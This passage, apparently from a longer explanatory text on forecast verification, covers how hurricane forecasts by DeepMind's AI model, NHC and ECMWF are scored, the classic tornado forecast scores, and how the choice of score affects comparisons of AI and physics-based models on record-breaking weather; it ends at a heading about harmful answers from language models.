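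Suppose the errors of individual forecasts have a standard deviation equal to 60% of their mean. Treating all 240 forecasts as independent would give the seasonal average a standard error of 4%. With 25 independent forecasts, the standard error is 12%, which is large enough to hide several years of ordinary progress.

The usual way to estimate a 95% interval without guessing the correlation is to resample whole storms. A computer draws 13 storms at random from the 13 in the record, allowing repeats and keeping all of each storm's forecasts together. It then calculates the average error, or the gap between two models. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Any given storm is missing from about 35% of the draws and appears at least twice in about 26%, so the GFS gap, which depends on Melissa, has a wide interval. Resampling individual forecasts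 would put some of Melissa's into nearly every draw and make the gap look far more certain than it is.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that describes DeepMind's model, resamples whole storms when comparing the model with its rivals. Others can do the same for the official forecasts, whose individual errors since 1970 are in a database that accompanies the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026). The method is limited when storms are few, because it can reweight the season's 13 storms but cannot add a kind of storm that did not occur.

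Counting the storms on which one model beats another is less sensitive to a single large miss than averaging their errors. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026) tested the DeepMind weather model on which the cyclone model builds. It predicted location better than the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. If the two models were equally good and storms were independent, DeepMind's would win at least nine storms out of ten only about 1% of the time. But a count of wins doesn't measure their size, so a model could win most storms narrowly while missing the others by hundreds of miles more than its rival.

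### The 2026 season up to September

The latest full comparison runs to September 6, 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, in which DeepMind had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model. Its five-day track error was as much as 30% below that of the official forecast. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones but less accurate than those from HCCA, an NHC method that combines several models and corrects for their past biases.

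Franklin's figures pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and the split in storm activity between the two oceans was extreme in 2026. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that the Atlantic had one hurricane and 16% of its usual activity on a measure that combines the strength and duration of storms. On the same measure, the two Pacific basins together had their most active season on record, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

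The mix of oceans matters because DeepMind's five-day advantage in 2025 was all in the Pacific. When the two oceans in the table are pooled, its advantage at five days is 6%. If only a tenth of the five-day forecasts had been for the Atlantic, with the same errors in each ocean, the advantage would have been 18%. So a large part of the apparent improvement between the two seasons could come from where the storms were. The remaining difference, from 18% to 30%, would need another explanation, such as a better model or luck.

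The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came in October. Conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) called this another huge win. But both NHC and Google DeepMind had warned after Melissa against judging the model by a single storm. In *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), NHC's science officer Wallace Hogsett says that performance over a whole season of storms matters more.

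The official forecast has also become a less independent benchmark for DeepMind's model. NHC's operations chief, Dan Brown, explains in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that NHC added the model to some of its own combined forecasts in 2026.

### How many seasons to average

If one season is too noisy, averaging several reduces the noise. But forecasts improve, so older seasons overstate the current error. The best number of seasons depends on how fast the error is falling and how much it varies from year to year.

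Let the true error fall by $d$ a year, and let each season's average differ from the true level by independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The season $k$ years ago then had an expected error $kd$ above the present level. Averaging the last $n$ seasons, from $k=0$ to $k=n-1$, gives a figure that is too high by

$$\frac{d\,(0+1+\dots+(n-1))}{n} = \frac{d(n-1)}{2}$$

and the noise in the average has variance $s^2/n$. The expected squared error, as an estimate of the current level, is the variance plus the square of the bias:

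$$\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2(n-1)^2}{4}$$

The first term shrinks with more seasons and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives $n^2(n-1) = 2s^2/d^2$. With $s=15\%$ of the current error and $d=4\%$, the best whole number is 3 years, though 4 is almost as good. With $d=1\%$, the best whole number is 8 years.

| Seasons averaged | Typical error of the estimate, $d=4\%$ | Typical error of the estimate, $d=1\%$ |
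|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 6.4% |

NHC usually averages errors over five years, which is a sensible compromise between shorter and longer windows. Its Atlantic track errors at one to three days have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, nearly 7% a year, which favours a window of two or three years. Intensity errors have fallen only modestly, and eastern Pacific track errors have levelled off recently, so longer windows suit both better.

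A downward trend in errors also makes a new season look good against the old average. If errors fall by 4% a year, an ordinary season should come in about 11% below the mean of the previous five. NHC's Atlantic track errors in 2025 were 5 to 14% below their previous five-year mean, which is roughly what the trend alone would produce.

Reducing the noise helps more than adjusting the length of the averaging window. If a regression on the baseline removes 67% of the yearly variance, as it might for one-day track forecasts, $s$ drops from 15% to 8.6%. With $d=4\%$, the typical error of a three-year average then falls from 9.5% to 6.4%.

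Another option is to fit a straight line through the past seasons and use its value for the latest one. Over ten seasons with $s=15\%$, this estimate has a standard error of 8.8% and no bias, as long as the trend is straight. It is slightly better than the best plain average when $d=4\%$ and clearly worse when $d=1\%$. It would be misleading if forecasts improved suddenly, as they may have when AI models arrived.

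### Testing a new model on old storms

NHC also ranks models over three seasons. For 2023 to 2025, the best Atlantic track guidance came from methods that combine several models, and the best individual model was ECMWF's physics-based one. DeepMind's model is not in the ranking because its live forecasts began only on June 12, 2025. NHC's one-season comparison required a model to be available at least two-thirds of the time, and DeepMind's had been available for less than one of the three seasons. Including it would have helped little, because comparing all the models on the same forecast cycles would have reduced the three seasons to one. A longer window therefore gives steadier rankings, but only of models that were already running when the window began.

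Retrospective testing avoids this problem by running the new model on the weather that preceded old storms, as Alet and colleagues did for storms of 2023 and 2024. Their comparison with the regional hurricane models that NHC uses included 216 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, twice the 108 in NHC's tables for 2025. They found that, at an average miss of 300 kilometres, DeepMind's model could forecast 27 hours further ahead than ECMWF's ensemble. That ensemble had itself gained about 22 hours of lead time between the decade centred on 2010 and the one centred on 2020. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) adds the 2025 season and shows a clear advantage at three days in each of the three years, for intensity as well as track, so a single lucky season cannot explain the result.

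Retrospective tests tend to make a model look more accurate than it would be in live use, because they can include information that nobody had at the time. Alet and colleagues started their retrospective forecasts from the best track, which NHC compiles after the storm, whereas live forecasts have to start from rougher estimates of the storm's position. NHC has found that CLIPER5's errors are substantially lower when it starts from best-track data. Developers may also have adjusted their design after seeing how earlier versions did on the same storms. However, Alet and colleagues gave ECMWF's ensemble an advantage it lacks in practice, by assuming that forecasters get it within six hours instead of the usual twelve.

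In a report on *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), a referee objected to the like-for-like rule itself. The paper scores a forecast only if every model in the comparison predicts that the storm will still exist at that time. A "cautious" system that loses many storms but forecasts the remaining few very well would therefore score well, so the referee asked for each system's hit rate alongside its errors. The same referee had evaluated DeepMind's live forecasts and found live conditions significantly harder than the standard tests, but DeepMind's intensity forecasts were still better than those from existing models.

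Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, who produced most of the live figures, also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so independent checks are useful. Chalumeau and colleagues provide one for track. For intensity, Nakamura (2026), in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか*, describes a University at Albany study of storms worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. It found that DeepMind's average errors were smaller than those of a US government hurricane model at one to five days.

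### A new version every season

DeepMind's hurricane forecasts come from more than one system. On September 25, 2025, in mid-season, the company replaced the part of the software that turns the neural network's output into a storm track and wind speed, after which intensity forecasts improved noticeably. In 2026 it increased the number of forecasts per storm from 50 to 1,000, and by September it was showing an experimental model called WeatherNext 3. The Albany study tested an older version, and Nakamura notes that the study did not establish whether the newer one has the same strengths and weaknesses.

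An average over several seasons therefore describes a mixture of versions. That does not make it useless. Suppose the latest version has run for one season and cut the error by $j$ at a stroke, after $n-1$ seasons with an older one. The $n$-season average is too high by $j(n-1)/n$, but it is also less noisy than the single new season. The two estimates are equally good when

$$j = s\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

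With $s=15\%$ and three seasons, that is 18%. If the update changed the error by less than this, including the old seasons still improves the estimate of how good the new version is. A forecaster deciding whether to adopt the update needs a different comparison, because an average of data mostly from the old version cannot show a change of 5 or 10%.

Running the old and new software on the same storms can show which is more accurate, because the difficulty of the season largely cancels out. Alet and colleagues did this for 2025, and also included the mixture of the two that forecasters actually received. Driverless-car developers can replay old trips in a simulator, but the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would. Replaying old storms is a much more trustworthy test because a hurricane does not react to its forecast.

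### Large misses

Even a well-chosen average can describe individual forecasts poorly. If nine forecasts miss by 100 nautical miles and a tenth misses by 600, the median error is 100 and the mean is 150, which is larger than nine of the misses and only a quarter of the tenth. In NHC's official track forecasts for 2021 to 2025, a few very bad forecasts raised the mean error above the median at every lead time in both oceans. The forecasts for the storm Philippe in 2023 were among the worst in the Atlantic.

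Two models with the same mean error can therefore pose very different risks for a town deciding whether to evacuate. Percentiles describe the large misses better. NHC already uses one to draw its forecast cone, the shape on public maps that shows where the storm's centre will probably go. It sizes the cone so that two-thirds of official errors over the past five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius at five days was 200 nautical miles, and a third of past errors were larger. But fewer storms lie beyond the higher percentiles, and the 99th may depend on a single storm like Philippe.

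Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors, but its forecasts swung back and forth while the official ones shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness because reversing an evacuation order is costly.

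The direction of the error also matters. A forecast that is 20 knots too low and one that is 20 knots too high add the same amount to the average error, but the first leaves people unprepared. The Albany study found that DeepMind's model tended to underestimate rapid strengthening and to forecast winds that were too weak, more so at longer lead times. The range of wind speeds it gave was also too narrow, so actual winds fell outside it too often.

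## Tornadoes and record-breaking weather: scoring forecasts of rare events

A hurricane track forecast is for a storm that already exists, so analysts can measure how far the predicted track was from the actual one. Most tornado forecasts are for days when no tornado forms. A tornado forecast can be wrong by missing a tornado or by warning of one that never forms, and anyone scoring it has to decide how many false warnings are as bad as one missed tornado.

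John Finley, a lieutenant in the US Army Signal Corps, began issuing routine tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the United States in 1884. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports a total of 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which predicted a tornado.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

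Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. But Gilbert pointed out the same year that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, as the statistician David Stephenson recounts. Accuracy hardly depends on the tornadoes, because 2,680 of Finley's 2,708 correct forecasts were of no tornado. Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) treats the episode as a landmark in the history of checking forecasts.

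### Scores for yes-or-no forecasts

Let $a$ be the number of hits, $b$ false alarms, $c$ misses and $d$ correct negatives. The usual alternatives to accuracy all give a score of zero to a forecaster who never warns.

| Score | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, $H$ | $a/(a+c)$ | 54.9% |
| False-alarm rate, $F$ | $b/(b+d)$ | 2.6% |
| Critical success index | $a/(a+b+c)$ | 22.8% |
| Peirce score | $H-F$ | 52.3% |

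The hit rate is what doctors call sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. Warnings can be unreliable even when the false-alarm rate is low. Finley's rate was 2.6%, yet 72 of his 100 warnings were false. The critical success index ignores correct negatives. Gilbert proposed it as one of two scores in answer to Finley and, according to Stephenson, called it the "ratio of verification". Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the last score in the table, also in 1884.

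Another common measure, the odds ratio $ad/bc$, is 45 for Finley, which means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times higher after a warning than after a forecast of no tornado. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian research centre, wrongly interprets this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. Those odds were 28 to 72.

The choice of score affects how readily a sensible forecaster will warn. Suppose Finley was considering one more warning, for a day when the chance of a tornado was $q$. The warning would raise his expected accuracy only if $q$ were above 50%, and his expected critical success index only if $q$ were above about 19%. For the Peirce score, the threshold is about 1.8%, because a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one hit offsets 54 false alarms.

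Chance also makes Finley's hit rate uncertain, despite the large number of forecasts, because the rate is based on only 51 tornadoes. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%.

### Why many scores shrink to zero

Most of these scores fall towards zero as the event becomes rarer, which makes forecasts of extremes look worthless. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) compared forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, Scotland, with 6,266 measurements. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate and false-alarm rate fell towards zero, and the odds ratio grew without limit.

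To see why, let $p$ be the base rate, and suppose forecasters issue exactly as many warnings as there are events. Under fairly weak conditions, when $p$ is small, hits make up a share of all forecasts close to

$$\frac{a}{n} \approx \kappa\,p^{1/\eta}, \qquad 0<\eta\le 1$$

Suppose an event occurs with probability $p$, a forecaster issues warnings with the same probability, and the two coincide with probability about $\kappa\,p^{1/\eta}$ when $p$ is small. Random warnings coincide with events with probability $p^2$, so they have $\eta=\tfrac12$. The hit rate is the probability that the two coincide divided by $p$, or about $\kappa\,p^{1/\eta-1}$, which goes to zero as events become rarer for any $\eta$ below 1. The false-alarm rate also falls, roughly in proportion to $p$.

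Ferro and Stephenson's extremal dependence index uses the logarithms of both rates:

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\log F-\log H}{\log F+\log H}$$

If we substitute the two approximations, the powers of $p$ cancel and the index tends to $2\eta-1$, which is 0 for random warnings and 1 for the best possible ones. The index measures how fast the hit rate falls as events get rarer, so the index itself need not fall. The table uses $\kappa=1$ and $\eta=0.8$.

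| Base rate | Hit rate | Critical success index | Peirce score | Odds ratio | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 56% | 39% | 51% | 25 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 19% | 31% | 66 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 10% | 18% | 263 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1,234 | 0.60 |

A second version, the symmetric index, gives the same value if one swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

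$$\text{SEDI} = \frac{\log F-\log H-\log(1-F)+\log(1-H)}{\log F+\log H+\log(1-F)+\log(1-H)}$$

Finley's forecasts score 0.72 on the first index and 0.75 on the second. However, Finley issued about twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes, and the limit above assumes the two numbers are equal. For an older index of the same family, Ferro and Stephenson advise moving the warning threshold until the numbers match and reporting the original bias separately. Moving the threshold requires forecasts on a scale, such as millimetres of rain, and Finley left only yes-or-no forecasts. According to ECMWF, researchers have since used the symmetric index on rainfall forecasts from the UK Met Office and ECMWF.

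Both extremal indices depend only on $H$ and $F$, which makes them useful for tracking a system over time. If a system has a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the event goes from occurring on 10% of days to 30%, the critical success index rises from 38% to 49%, although the system is no better at distinguishing days with the event from days without it. The extremal indices stay the same. But if a change of season alters both the base rate and the difficulty of forecasting, $H$ and $F$ will also change, as they should.

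### AI models and record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested AI models on rarer events than most earlier studies had used. They divided the globe into a grid and counted a record whenever a land cell in 2020 went above its highest or below its lowest value for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

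Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but on record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues found the same result for 2018 and concluded that the models have a structural problem with weather beyond their training data, as if each had a soft cap near the old record.

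### A perfect forecast that looks too low

Suppose the best available information makes five temperatures equally likely tomorrow: 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C. The old record is 39 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 38 °C, and developers typically train AI models that forecast a single value to minimise squared error or a similar measure. On days that break the record, the temperature is 40 or 42 °C, which averages 41 °C, so the forecast is 3 °C too low on average. On days above 41 °C, it is 4 °C too low. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the temperature breaks the record, even though no forecast based on the same information has a smaller expected squared error.

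Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result. Choosing days because the outcome $Y$ exceeded a threshold $t$ discards the low outcomes that the forecast rightly allowed for, so

$$E[Y \mid Y>t] > E[Y]$$

and raising $t$ can only widen the gap. The growing shortfall that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not evidence of a cap in itself.

Judging forecasts only on record days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who says 41 °C every day has an average squared error of 1 on record days, compared with 10 for one who honestly forecasts the mean. Over all days, the exaggerator's error is 17 and the honest forecaster's is 8.

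Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and simulated it. Their outcomes followed a standard normal distribution, and a perfect forecaster could predict one-third of the variance. A deliberately bad forecaster added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the bad one. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. This reversal disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because the perfect forecasts then have little error for exaggeration to correct.

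Zhang and colleagues addressed the dilemma in three ways. First, they also reported errors over all days. Second, they checked how many of the records each model forecast actually occurred, and how many of the records that occurred it had forecast, at a range of warning thresholds. HRES did better. Third, they compared HRES with GraphCast's operational version only where both had forecast a record, which avoids selecting cases by their outcome. HRES again did better.

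### What each score rewards

Several scores are designed to emphasize extremes, and they treat misses and false alarms very differently. Let $x$ be a single-valued forecast, $y$ the outcome and $t$ the old record.

Squared error restricted to observed extremes averages $(x-y)^2$ over the cases with $y>t$. It penalises misses and forecasts of the wrong size when a record is broken, but it doesn't penalise false alarms, because the average excludes cases with $y \le t$.

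Threshold-weighted squared error, from Taggart's *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021), averages over every case:

$$s_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}(x-y)^2 & \text{hit}\\ (y-t)^2 & \text{miss}\\ (x-t)^2+2(x-t)(t-y) & \text{false alarm}\\ 0 & \text{correct negative}\end{cases}$$

The score's expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true mean, so exaggerating does not improve it. But the score penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. If the forecast is 2 °C below the record and the outcome is 2 °C above, the penalty is 4. If the forecast is 2 °C above and the outcome is 2 °C below, the penalty is 12.

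The remaining scores are for forecasts that give probabilities. The Brier score for a record is $(P-o)^2$, where $P$ is the forecast chance that the record will be broken and $o$ is 1 if it is broken and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is $q(1-P)^2+(1-q)P^2$, which is lowest at $P=q$. The Brier score is therefore proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A forecast of $P=1$ when the record stands and a forecast of $P=0$ when it is broken both score 1. The score does not depend on how far the weather exceeds the record.

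The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold $z$. If $G(z)$ is the forecast chance of an outcome no higher than $z$,

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(G(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in degrees, and for a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error. The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at $t$ instead of $-\infty$. It still includes every day, so it penalizes probability placed above the record when no record falls, and the penalty for a miss grows as the outcome goes further beyond the record. For single-valued forecasts, a miss and a false alarm get the same penalty if the outcome in the first exceeds the record by as much as the forecast in the second.

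The table gives average scores for the city with five equally likely temperatures, and lower scores are better. The first forecaster reports the chance of each temperature, or the mean temperature when a score needs a single number. The second always reports the mean. The third picks one of the five temperatures at random each day, which is roughly what one run of a physics-based model does. The fourth always forecasts 41 °C.

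| Score | All five chances | Mean, 38 °C | Random pick | Always 41 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all days | 8 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Squared error, record days only | 10 | 10 | 18 | 1 |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Brier score for a record | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| CRPS, all days | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| CRPS, record days only | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
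| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.60 |

The exaggerator wins only in the two rows that leave out ordinary days. A record falls on 40% of days in this city, yet the best single forecast under threshold-weighted squared error never predicts one, because one number cannot express a 40% chance. A forecast of 10 °C would score just as well as one of 38 °C.

Proper weighted scores encourage honest forecasts, but they do not necessarily make better use of scarce data. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast distribution with one whose tails were too heavy, using samples with about five expected observations in the tail. When the tail was extreme, a test based on an ordinary score over all outcomes detected the difference far more often than tests based on weighted scores, because it also used the observations outside the tail. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*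 (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful when a forecast is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere. A test based on an ordinary score could reject such a forecast for errors its users don't care about.

### The same forecasts under different scores

Zhang and Lerch also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested how much the choice of score mattered. It compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer model, Aurora, using the same kind of local records and forecasts one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. It scored all four models against the same reference data.

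When squared error was calculated only on observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, as in the April study. On threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. The table shows why the two measures rank the models differently. Its last column is calculated from the published miss and false-alarm figures.

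| Record | Model | Share of records missed | Share of warnings that were false | Forecast records per observed record | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 27% |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 24% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 36% |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 32% |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 23% |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 9% |

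HRES forecasts records more often than Aurora, so it catches more of them but also gives more false alarms. Aurora seldom forecasts a record but is usually right when it does. Restricting the score to observed records leaves out false alarms. Threshold-weighted squared error penalizes them heavily, and they make up 65% to 86% of HRES's total on that score. On the critical success index, which counts misses and false alarms equally, HRES is slightly ahead for heat and cold and far ahead for wind. The case for HRES therefore rests partly on a score that counts false alarms.

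Biegert and colleagues also separated how much information a forecast contains from how well its values match what happened. They replaced each forecast with the average outcome that followed forecasts of about that size, keeping the forecasts in order. The improvement in the score measures miscalibration, and the remaining error reflects how much information the forecast contains. The models contained roughly the same information about records, except Pangu-Weather, which had less. Most of the difference in threshold-weighted squared error between the models came from miscalibration.

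An earlier study with the same aim, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), converted single-valued forecasts into probabilities before scoring them and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. Both studies adjusted the forecasts using the same outcomes they then used to score them. They therefore measured what a user could learn from a model after an ideal correction, which is more than the forecast provides as issued.

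### AI forecasts that give probabilities

The other two studies of October 2026 compared ensembles instead of single-valued forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for land in 2022 made two to ten days ahead. The AI systems were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of an earlier DeepMind model. They took the records to be broken from 1979 to 2021. The table shows each AI system's skill relative to the ECMWF ensemble, measured by the threshold-weighted CRPS with the old record as the threshold.

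| Record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind, without GenCast-mini | 16% to 19% | positive but smaller |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | negative |

They then raised the threshold beyond the record in steps of one standard deviation, calculated from how each month's extreme varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI ensembles' skill in two-day forecasts rose to between 55% and 62%. In ten-day wind forecasts, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 fell about 5% behind the ECMWF ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

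The heat figures need caution, partly because only 28 cases lay that far beyond the record. Each was one grid cell at one time, and neighbouring cells may belong to the same heatwave. The skill also came largely from ECMWF's false alarms, since its ensemble gave these extreme temperatures about eight times as much probability as their observed frequency justified. Even with the threshold set at the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day forecasts came from occasions when no record fell. When records did fall, its full CRPS was 3% worse than ECMWF's, and in the 28 most extreme cases it was 18% worse. Those two comparisons include only cases where a record fell, so they favour an ensemble that predicts too many records. Still, the evidence for heat is much stronger for avoiding false alarms than for foreseeing heatwaves. For cold, the AI ensembles did improve on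 ECMWF in the most extreme cases that occurred.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, studied only heat, on a much finer grid and up to five days ahead. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, with the raw ECMWF ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it, since weather services rarely issue the raw one. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the raw ensemble's (90% interval 23% to 26%), WeatherGen's was 21% better and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better.

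Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the raw ECMWF ensemble. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the corrected ensemble. This measure again covers only days when a record fell, so it does not penalize a system for predicting too many records. The corrected ensemble missed the fewest records but predicted nearly 40% more than occurred. WeatherNext 2 missed almost as few and predicted about the right number, which is much stronger evidence of skill.

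### Which version of the weather counts as true

Most grid cells contain no thermometer, so researchers score forecasts against reconstructions that combine observations with a weather model. One is ERA5, which covers several decades with a fixed model. Another is the analysis that HRES starts each forecast from, which is made with a newer model at higher resolution. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat-record cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

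Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how this affects rankings, using the single-valued forecasts of 2020. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of forecasts made two days ahead. Both columns use the same forecasts and the same selected records, and differ only in the data used to measure the error.

| Records in ERA5 | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
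| Heat, °C | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat, °C | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Wind, m/s | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind, m/s | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

For heat, which forecast wins depends on the reference. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice, measuring HRES against its own analysis and the AI models against ERA5. On these figures, that would give 0.87 against 1.42, a large win for HRES that depends on using a different reference for each. To check this, they also measured HRES and the operational AI models against the HRES analysis alone. HRES still won, but that is the reference most favourable to it.

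The AI ensembles' scores also depend on the reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, when scored against the HRES analysis, three of the four generally lost their advantage at the ordinary heat record, though most regained it further out. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which its developers had adjusted to that analysis. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, switching from the HRES analysis to ERA5 gave the ECMWF ensemble a better Brier score than both AI models for records forecast three days ahead.

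Weather stations provide the best available check, although both reconstructions use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% better at 72 hours and 16% better at 84. Both models' gains were larger when measured against the HRES analysis.

### What remains of the April finding

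Zhang and colleagues established that single-valued AI models, used as issued, forecast far too few records. Taken literally, Aurora's temperature forecasts for 2022 missed 73% of heat records, which matters to a warning service whatever the cause. The reference data also don't fully explain the AI models' weakness in wind, since HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records under every combination of reference data that Van Velthoven and colleagues tried. But the AI models did better against ERA5 in cases where both they and HRES had forecast a wind record, so HRES's advantage depends partly on how one selects the cases.

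The replies do not fully explain why HRES did better on records. Wessel and colleagues attribute its small errors there to its being a single physical run, which is not pulled towards the mean. But in the example above, a temperature drawn at random from the correct distribution does worse than the mean even on record days, 18 against 10, because the draw adds random error. To do better on records, HRES must be biased towards extremes, use information the AI models lack, or be scored against reference data that favours it. It did over-forecast heat records in 2022, and the reference data clearly helped it on temperature. For wind, where it forecast about the right number of records, it seems likely to have some real advantage.

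Probabilistic AI models now mostly beat the leading physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, although Zhang and colleagues expected them to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same history. The broader claim that AI models cannot go beyond the weather they learned from has therefore not held up for temperature. But none of the four studies establishes how the models would handle weather unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a global model may already have trained on similar temperatures.

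### The limits of scoring tails

Better scores cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for many properties of a distribution's extreme tail, no scoring function makes reporting the true value the best strategy. Biegert and colleagues cite this result for the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the probability of larger and larger extremes falls. Applying a proper score to a forecast of the whole distribution does not solve the problem, because a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best one.

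The CRPS shows how this happens. If the true distribution is $G_0$ and the forecaster reports $G$, the expected loss from the mistake is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(G(z)-G_0(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

Suppose temperatures above the old record are impossible, and a forecaster wrongly gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to a temperature 10 °C beyond it. The loss from this mistake is $0.001^2\times 10$, or 0.00001 °C, whereas ordinary forecasts score around 1 °C. Starting the integral at the record removes the ordinary errors from the total but leaves this loss just as small. If the forecaster cuts the probability to 1 in 10,000, the loss becomes a hundred times smaller, even though the forecaster is still giving a chance to an impossible temperature.

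Analysts can compare predicted and observed frequencies directly when the weather crosses a threshold fairly often. For events more extreme than any on record, they have to rely on assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail or on atmospheric physics.

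## Harmful answers from language models: forecasting from a small test to wide use

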